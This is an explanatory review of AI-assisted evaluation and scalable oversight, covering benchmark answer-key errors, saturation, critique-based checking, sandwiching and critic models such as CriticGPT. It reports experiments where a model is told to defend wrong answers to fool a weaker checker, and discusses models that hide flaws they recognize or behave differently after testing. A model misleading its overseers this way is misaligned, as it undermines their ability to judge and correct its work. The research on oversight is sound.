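# AI-Assisted Human Evaluation and Question Writing for Models Beyond Unaided Human Ability

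## What evaluation asks of people, and where unaided people fall short

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers and outside researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Benchmarks have long shaped the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the rise of today's neural networks to ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which an eight-layer network beat the other programs by a wide margin in 2012.

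Every benchmark score requires people to write the questions, establish the right answers, and compare the model's answers with them. People used to do all three without much help because they knew more than the programs they were testing. On many subjects they no longer know more, and AI systems now help with each task.

### One question and its three jobs

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, with contributions from nearly 1,000 specialists. One sample question shows what the work involves. It is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The answer is the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

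An item is one such question together with its reference answer and grading rule. Whoever wrote the hummingbird item had to supply the question, the answer and a written rationale. The question had to be precise, have one answer that specialists would accept, and be hard to answer with a quick web search. Before a text-only question of this kind could be submitted, the organizers' software also tested it on six models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rejected it if any of them answered correctly. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers.

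Graders mark a model's answer against the question author's answer, called the answer key. A key can be wrong, and keeping only the questions that models miss makes wrong keys more common among those kept, because a model counts as missing a question whenever its answer differs from the key. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of 70,000 draft questions had a wrong key and that no model repeated the author's mistake. All 2,100 would pass the screen, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions kept.

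Raters, the people who judge a model's output or a test question, check the key. Here they were reviewers with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Even so, Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a question writer's rationale if that would take more than five minutes, which is probably too short to find the right paper on hummingbird tails, let alone read it. The organizers therefore added audits, in which experts worked through samples of 200 questions and the question writers could reply to objections. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health.

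Disagreement among reviewers does not prove that an answer key is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that was essential for confirming the answer. If the organizers had counted a question as flawed whenever a single reviewer dissented, the 18% would have risen to 25%. Some questions also draw on the contributor's own experiments, which an outsider cannot look up.

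An AI assistant, meaning an AI system that helps a rater or a question writer, could speed up such an audit by flagging items that look faulty. Its precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Suppose 30 of 200 items are faulty, and the assistant flags 40 items, 24 of which are faulty. Its precision is 24/40, or 60%, and its recall is 24/30, or 80%. The raters then check 40 items instead of 200, but 16 of those are sound, and six faulty items stay in the test. An assistant that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 15%, and would save no work. Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because the raters only have to check the 40 flags, whereas measuring recall requires somebody to find the flaws that the assistant missed.

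Phan and colleagues used an AI grader, a system that scores answers without a person judging each one. They chose o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and instructed it not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key. It decides only whether the model's final answer matches the key, with some allowance for format, so that a fraction can match a decimal. This makes grading cheap and almost mechanical, but it relies entirely on the key being correct. If whoever wrote the hummingbird question miscounted the tendons, a model that counts them correctly loses the point, and the grading step won't reveal the mistake.

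Such matching works only because Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no single string to match, so graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points. A rubric for a book summary might give three points for correctly stating the book's main argument, add two for covering its evidence, and subtract two for describing an event that never happens in the book. Either a rater or an AI grader can apply the rubric.

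### Pace and expertise

A rater may be able to judge a piece of work but not have the time. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a book summary. Anybody can reject a summary that is gibberish, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book. That takes hours, and a model can write the next summary in seconds, so raters can fall behind.

Evaluation can also fail because raters lack expertise. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do the same for a PhD-level solution. Another week with the solution would not help a rater who lacks the training.

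The two shortfalls call for different help. When time is short, an AI assistant can find the passage that supports each sentence of the summary, so the rater reads a few pages instead of four hundred. The rater can still settle any single dispute by opening the book. The people running the evaluation can measure how useful the assistant is by having raters read the whole book for a small sample of summaries and comparing their verdicts with the assisted ones.

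None of this applies to the PhD-level solution. Highlighting the important lines will not enable a rater to follow an argument that was beyond them before. The assistant has to turn the question into one the rater can answer, for instance by producing a specific number for which a claimed formula fails. Otherwise the rater is just trusting the assistant. Evaluators also lack the slow, careful verdict that served as a check on the book summaries, so they have to bring in better experts or test the arrangement on problems whose answers they already know.

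In practice the boundary depends on who is available. A specialist in bird anatomy might judge the hummingbird item in a minute, but a benchmark organizer who knows no such specialist cannot judge it. Huyen points out that people often turn to AI because experts are too expensive, too slow or out of reach. Being unable to reach an expert is a less serious problem than having no competent person anywhere, but to the organizer the two look much the same.

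### When ordinary testing stops working

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give a name to the point at which these shortfalls defeat ordinary testing. They call it the post-comprehension regime, and define it as the situation in which current ways of benchmarking can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

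1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier, that is, questions hard enough to separate the best models.
2. No trustworthy answer key is available. A model may propose a reference answer, but people cannot practically verify it.
3. People cannot grade an answer as a whole.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a real challenge from an ambiguous or badly posed question.

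A test can be designed to avoid one of these conditions and still be exposed to another. The hummingbird item asks for a single number, so nobody has to grade a long answer. Marro and colleagues note that, by contrast, confirming that all of a 50-page proof is valid may be infeasible, even where a grader could check a single disputed step. But the hummingbird item's short answer does not make its answer key or its difficulty label more reliable. When all six screening models miss an item, the organizers see the same result whether the question is hard, the wording allows two counts, or the author's answer is wrong.

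Keeping answers short also limits what a test can measure. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not, alone, suggest that a model can do research unaided. The work that people most want to evaluate is often a long proof, a large program or a plan, and the hard part is grading the whole.

The faster the best models improve, the sooner people run out of questions that separate them. Mathematics provides the clearest record of this. By Marro and colleagues' account, GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems from 2021, lasted roughly three years before a model passed 90%. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to be far harder, with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13%, by GPT-5 Pro. Marro and colleagues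 cite 31.3% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about a year after the 13% record, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% for the new model. That score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from a second version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version followed a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the final jump may come from the repairs.

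Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI announced two more such results for GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models and 62.7% with its standard software. This 37-point gap for one model means that whether the test is saturated depends partly on the setup. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a security firm co-founder's statement that the firm's AI agents had beaten every public cybersecurity test within four weeks.

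*Humanity's Last Exam* has also become dated. When it launched in early 2025, the eight models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, and they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced the exam in its index with a refined version of 1,000 questions. For another test in the index, it removed saturated questions and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Both changes matter when scores are near the top of the scale. If every expert disagreement in the original exam reflected a wrong answer in the key, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing the key's errors.

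Marro and colleagues conclude that people can no longer reliably produce hard questions with verified answers, and they propose a protocol in which models write the questions and attack one another's answers while people rule on narrow claims of error. Their conclusion is plausible for research mathematics, but some recent work on easy questions suggests that it is too broad for questions in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. People can evidently still write questions that distinguish between strong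 models and have answers anyone can check. However, these questions measure how often a model slips on simple tasks, so they cannot replace a test of the most difficult work it can do.

Some test makers now collect unsolved problems instead of writing questions. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open as of August 2026, so there is no answer key. The problems are written in the formal language Lean, in which a program can check a proof line by line. This removes the need for both an answer key and a person able to grade the answer, at least where somebody can state the problem formally. Marro and colleagues caution that people must still make sure the formal statement says what they meant. Most of what people ask of AI systems has no such statement. The November 2026 update from the independent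 evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes the general difficulty in its full title, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Its best-known proposals include amplification and debate. The field focuses mainly on training such systems, but Huyen notes that training them also requires a reliable way to evaluate them.

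## Whether checking is easier than solving, and how to test it

Assisted evaluation, like most of scalable oversight, rests on a short argument:

1. Judging an answer is easier than producing it.
2. An AI assistant can point to the parts of the answer that matter for the judgment.
3. A person can judge those parts.
4. So a person with an assistant can judge work that they could not have done themselves.

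Checking a PhD-level solution may be easier than finding it but still far too hard for the rater. The argument therefore holds only if the assistant makes checking easy enough for the rater, and how much it can help depends on the kind of work.

### Four kinds of work

Suppose a model has written a function to count the days between two dates. An assistant can run the function on thousands of inputs and report a failing test, in which the function returns one day for February 28 to March 1, 2024. A rater who cannot program can open a calendar, see that 2024 had a February 29, and count two. All three premises hold in this example. The failing input is a witness, a small piece of evidence that proves an error and that someone can check alone. The rater still needs to know what the function is for, because one day would be right for interest calculations that ignore leap days.

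A long proof is harder to check. Suppose a forty-page proof about all whole numbers splits them into cases by their remainder on division by four, but never deals with remainder three. Reading the proof is easier than inventing it, but every line is correct, so a rater who goes line by line finds nothing wrong. If an assistant names the missing case, the rater only has to look for that case, which is manageable if the proof lists its cases openly. But if the model replies that a lemma on page 31 covers remainder three, the rater has to understand the lemma and may be no better off. A confirmed gap shows that the proof fails, but the theorem may still be true.

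How hard it is to check a claim about the scientific literature depends largely on the claim's form. One paper is enough to confirm that at least one trial found that a drug lowers blood pressure, or to refute the claim that no trial has found this. Confirming that no trial has found it means repeating the whole search. An assistant can supply the paper and the page, but a lay rater who sees that the passage is there may not know that the trial used ten times the usual dose, or that the journal later retracted the paper.

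All the assumptions behind AI-assisted checking are weaker for a strategic recommendation, such as that a city should build a tram line instead of buying buses. To judge whether the tram is better, a rater also has to think through the buses, which is most of the work of writing the recommendation. An assistant can point out an addition error in the cost table and the rater can confirm it, but the tram may still be the right choice at the corrected price. The decisive point may be a forecast of ridership in 2045, which nobody can check yet.

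### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A function that returns one day when the calendar gives two is wrong, whatever it does on other dates. But it may still fail on some input even if the assistant has tried a thousand others and found no error. How much that should reassure a rater depends on the assistant's recall, the share of wrong answers in which it finds an error. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the raters confirm only real errors. With a recall of 80%, 76 answers have no confirmed error, and six of those (8%) are wrong. With a recall of 40%, 88 have no confirmed error, and 18 of those (20%) are wrong. A rater looking at just one of these answers can't tell which recall the assistant has.

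In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when passed checks together provide a guarantee. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. Their prover is a language model, and their verifier is a person who asks for one detail at a time and checks it. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. A passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing an error no matter how cleverly the model answered.

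Two bounds describe each check. The false-pass bound, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The execution bound, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake, so it passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For *n* checks with the same bounds, it passes them all with a probability of at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

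In one of their examples, a model claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. To check the product without redoing the multiplication, the person draws a random string of zeros and ones, uses a calculating tool to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by it, and compares the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does each check correctly about 99% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product is then at most about 50% after one check, 25% after two, 13% after three, 6.5% after four and 3.3% after five.

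Each extra check also raises the risk of rejecting a correct answer, because the model may reply badly or the person may slip in any round. Over five rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to 91%. The alternative is for the person to redo the whole multiplication at once. Zhang and colleagues assume the person gets this right 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. Five small checks therefore meet a 5% target for false acceptance that the single large check misses. But this result depends on the assumed figures. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of the large check, it meets the target too.

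Few tasks break up so conveniently. Another of their examples is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A faulty schedule may violate only one of them, so a random draw has a 1% chance of hitting it. If the organizer checks correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks in a row to bring the upper limit on the chance of accepting a faulty one below 5%, and a sound schedule's guaranteed chance of passing all 332 is practically zero. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far better. Random line checks would be useless for the proof with the missing case, since the gap is not in any line. The tram recommendation has no list of requirements to draw from.

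The bound on false acceptance holds against a prover of any ability, so in principle it covers superhuman work, which no experiment with today's models can do. But someone has to justify *q* and *c* for each task, and Zhang and colleagues have no method for deriving them from free-form conversation. An average success rate from a trial would not be enough to justify *c*, because a model could present accurate details in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks reliably.

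### Judging a critique instead of the answer

When a whole answer is too hard to judge, a rater can instead judge a critique of it, a written claim that the answer contains a specific flaw. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this is easier, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them multiple-choice exam questions, 64 in each of five sets. Some people answered the questions. Others read two worked answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and chose an answer of their own. At the next level, people read both answers and two such critiques before choosing. Two of the sets had one further level.

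Accuracy rose at every level. On high-school mathematics it went from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8%. On English reading it went from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2%, while the average time per question fell from 18.4 to 14.2 minutes.

But people at the higher levels could see other people's work, and those minutes don't include the time spent producing it. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. This comparison shrinks the advantage, in places to almost nothing. On questions from the Chinese civil service exam, accuracy rose from 69.7% for people working alone to 85.9% for people judging critiques, but a majority vote among people who had simply answered the question reached 83.6%, a difference of one or two questions out of 64.

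The same people then judged the work of two AI models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on harder questions where the models outscored them. Here the models wrote everything up to the last step.

| Questions and model | People alone | Model's first answers | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
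| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In all four rows, people who read the model's answers did better than the model, and far better than they had done alone. This supports the idea that people can judge work they could not produce. However, the margins over the model are small. The gap between 53.1% and 46.1%, for example, is only four or five questions. The evidence that each further level makes judging easier is weaker, since the last level did worse than the one before it in three of the four rows.

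The choice of questions also helped, because Wen and colleagues left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This suits a study of disagreements, but it removes the cases where the model is consistently wrong and a rater would see the same mistake twice. Their separate runs with models as critics suggest how much this matters. Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers was right, but 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

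### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether assistance worked, but assistance matters most on questions nobody can already answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group has to get reliable results from the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on a lot of medical text but also on a lot of what random internet users write about medicine.

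One commenter on Cotra's post was skeptical because people have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but the commenter would still expect a better contract from an owner who is also a legal expert. The objection applies to the step where a person judges what the assistant points to, because an owner who doesn't know which clauses matter can't ask the right questions about them.

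*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used existing answer keys in place of live experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering multiple-choice questions. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

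| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts (untimed for QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model beat people alone and the model alone by wide margins. The QuALITY group often asked the model for a quotation and then checked it against the story. The MMLU group had no text to search, so they asked about each answer option in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. They also sometimes accepted the model's confident false statements, an error called over-reliance. When the MMLU group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

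The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Each group began with five people, but they excluded the best performer from each because that person was the only one who had beaten the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. People supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have that feedback, so they would have to work out for themselves when a method had become reliable. The model is also now outdated. With plain prompting it scored 57.2% on MMLU, the same as the participants scored without its help.

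### GPQA and the disappearing expert

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues introduced in November 2023, has scores for both groups that sandwiching needs, experts and non-experts. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a skilled outsider could not answer them even with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access. People with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes, while skilled non-experts scored 34%. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* explains that specialists also tried one another's questions to make sure that, for example, the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

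An expert score of 74% is low for people who are supposed to know the right answers. According to an NYU post on mistakes in benchmarks, up to 26% of the questions in GPQA's extended set are faulty. In a sandwiching experiment, those faults would cause some correct raters to be marked wrong. Researchers therefore often prefer GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality.

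GPQA has since become too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has retired its *GPQA Diamond* test as saturated. With an assistant that good, a rater who accepted every answer would be right about 96% of the time, so researchers could hardly tell careful oversight from blind trust. To keep using GPQA to study oversight, they have to pick a weaker assistant or instruct a strong one to argue for wrong answers.

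### Weak models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model in place of the person. Zhang and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond. One model defended an answer, and a smaller one questioned it and then accepted or rejected the answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers without any revision, and 7 of 47 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

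The same pair did much worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, still did fairly well on these questions. Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

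Such runs are a cheap way to find where a method breaks, but weak models are poor substitutes for people in some respects. They do not tire, and they may share the strong model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues also ran their critique levels with models alone and found that the critiques mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. Those results alone would have suggested that recursive critique barely works, although people did benefit from it.

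### Past the best experts

All of these experiments use questions with known answers, so applying their results to superhuman work requires extrapolation. Cotra thinks this is reasonable because, if the same tools help people at several skill levels and in several fields, there is no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Cotra concedes that such projects are not designed to catch a model that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

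The argument is more convincing for small steps than for large ones. Haiku's questioning worked on graduate-level science but failed on harder questions, and without an answer key nobody could have told that its approval no longer indicated a correct answer. A better experiment would widen the gap between rater and model in stages and test whether the benefit persists. The only hint of this with people comes from Wen and colleagues' study, which used two model sizes. On the English questions, people who read the small model's answers outscored it by 7 points, while people who read the large model's answers outscored it by 1.6. In mathematics the margin fell from 7 points to 5.5. The benefit was smaller with the stronger model in both subjects, but these differences amount to only a few questions, too few to establish a trend.

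## AI critiques as help for human graders

An AI assistant that writes critiques is usually called a critic. It receives a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer, and writes a comment saying what is wrong with each. The rater then keeps, edits or deletes each comment, adds any flaws the critic missed, and grades the answer.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. The critic model quotes that line and flags that a user could get around it with a similarly named folder. The rater can confirm this with one made-up path, /safedir2/passwords.txt, which begins with the right characters but lies outside the folder. The critic also flags that the function opens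 files only for reading, although the user didn't ask for anything else. A careful rater would keep the first comment and delete the second.

### Flaws in summaries

The first large test of such help used summaries. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to summarize one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. One of their texts is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique is that the summary should mention the game.

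Raters then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Some saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. For summaries written by the model, raters working alone found something to criticize in 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while raters with help found something in 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

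Raters who list more flaws with a model's help could just be accepting whatever it suggests. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summaries' writers considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with help, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

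The task took raters ten minutes at most, and they could have settled any doubt by reading the text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critiques help people who are short of time or attention, but much weaker evidence about raters who lack the expertise to judge a critique.

### Recognizing a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model writes good answers, recognizes flawed ones, and explains the flaws. To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and chose between them in three ways. A random choice measures how well the model writes. Choosing the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed adds its ability to recognize flaws. To measure explanation, they had the model critique both answers and chose the one whose critique a person judged less serious.

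Choosing summaries by the model's own ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The model could evidently detect some bad summaries without giving the rater a convincing reason. Ratings also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

The gap between recognizing a flaw and explaining it matters for honesty because the rater sees only the explanation. If a model can tell that its answer is poor but its critique doesn't mention the flaw, the rater may approve work that the model would have rejected. Training models to point out every flaw they can recognize would remove that risk, but it would not help with flaws they fail to recognize.

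A gap does not prove that a model has detected flaws it leaves out of its critiques, though. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, and mark the summary down without detecting any particular flaw. The gap is also hard to measure. McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify code as sound or buggy, and examined the tenth of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Their critic models still caught the bug in about 54% of these cases, so the classifier's verdict was a poor guide to what a model could find.

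### Planting bugs to train a critic

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT and built it from a model of the GPT-4 family. They wanted a method for work that has no answer key, but somebody still had to know what was wrong with the code in order to say whether a critique was any good. Their solution was to plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
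2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the code together with the description from step 1.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

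Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. But the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the mistakes models typically make, and CriticGPT learned to leave kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs out of its critiques.

The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They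 think some people could surely have done better than the models.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also tested natural errors, meaning mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted person's 63% of the time, and the critique of a person working with CriticGPT to an unassisted person's 60% of the time. The paper describes the 60% figure as the rate at which people with help "outperform" those without it. That is generous, because the figure measures which critique another contractor preferred, not who judged the code correctly.

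McAleese and colleagues found no significant benefit from critiques when they measured whether people judged solutions correctly. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard competition problem, one right and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The critic was an early version that wrote only one critique per solution, whereas the researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people. A stronger critic might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that critiques people like also help them judge correctly.

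A trial on ChatGPT's training data is more encouraging. It covered answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. In 24% of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, reviewers who saw its critique found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 24% covers only flagged answers.

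### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues added a search step that lets the people running the evaluation choose the balance. The program forces the critic to quote a passage, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. That yields 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest total of

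reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 2.0, and one with five has a score of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6.

The best setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Imagine a batch of programs with 100 real bugs between them:

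| | Short critiques | Long critiques | Long critiques after a rater's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| Invented bugs reported | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 72% |
| Recall | 40% | 70% | 65% |

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge whether a comment is worth showing by multiplying the chance that it is right by what a real find saves, then subtracting the effort of checking it and the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. If checking a comment takes ten minutes, a false alarm wastes another five, and a real find saves 30, the average comment in the long critiques is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 minutes. But the comments added by moving from short to long critiques lose time on average. Only 30 of these 90 comments are real, so each is worth 30/3 − 10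 − 5 × 2/3, a loss of about 3.3 minutes. The move is worthwhile only if a real find saves more than 40 minutes, as finding a security hole probably does and finding a clumsy variable name does not.

The last column of the table shows what a person can contribute. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, contractors working with CriticGPT began with its comments already filled in. They often deleted some but seldom added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and far more thorough than those of contractors working alone. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of contractors working alone. This is what one would expect from raters who mostly delete, since deleting comments can raise precision but not recall. Still, contractors and CriticGPT together achieved a better balance of precision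 and recall than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting.

### Marking translation errors in advance

Experts can evaluate translations unaided, but it takes them a long time. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, hired 21 professional translators to mark the errors in English-to-German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a system built on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors. The system leaned towards marking too much, because a translator can delete a wrong mark faster than they can search a whole passage for a missing one.

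The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but this overstates the help because the number of marks per segment (a sentence or so) also rose, from 0.45 to 1.63. The time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Skipping the segments in which the AI had found no errors would have saved more, cutting the budget by about 24% and changing the order of only one pair of translation systems. If the skipped segments took an average amount of time, the two savings together would come to about a third.

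Zouhar and colleagues checked for over-reliance by adding nonsense to some translations and leaving it unmarked. Translators with help marked the nonsense 71% of the time, against 56% for those without. But translators with help scored the intact translation above the spoiled one only 76% of the time, against 86% for those without. Translators with help agreed with each other more closely, but that may be partly because they all started from the same marks.

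### A test set for critics

Anyone who wants to compare critics needs answers whose flaws are already known. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five sets of them:

| Set | Contents | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | A GPT-4 model corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed each one |
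| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | A GPT-4 model made the errors itself, and clinicians described them |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Models argued for opposite answers, and experts marked each sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | A GPT-4 model drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them |
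| Python650 | 648 programming problems, half with a buggy solution | GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers confirmed them with test cases |

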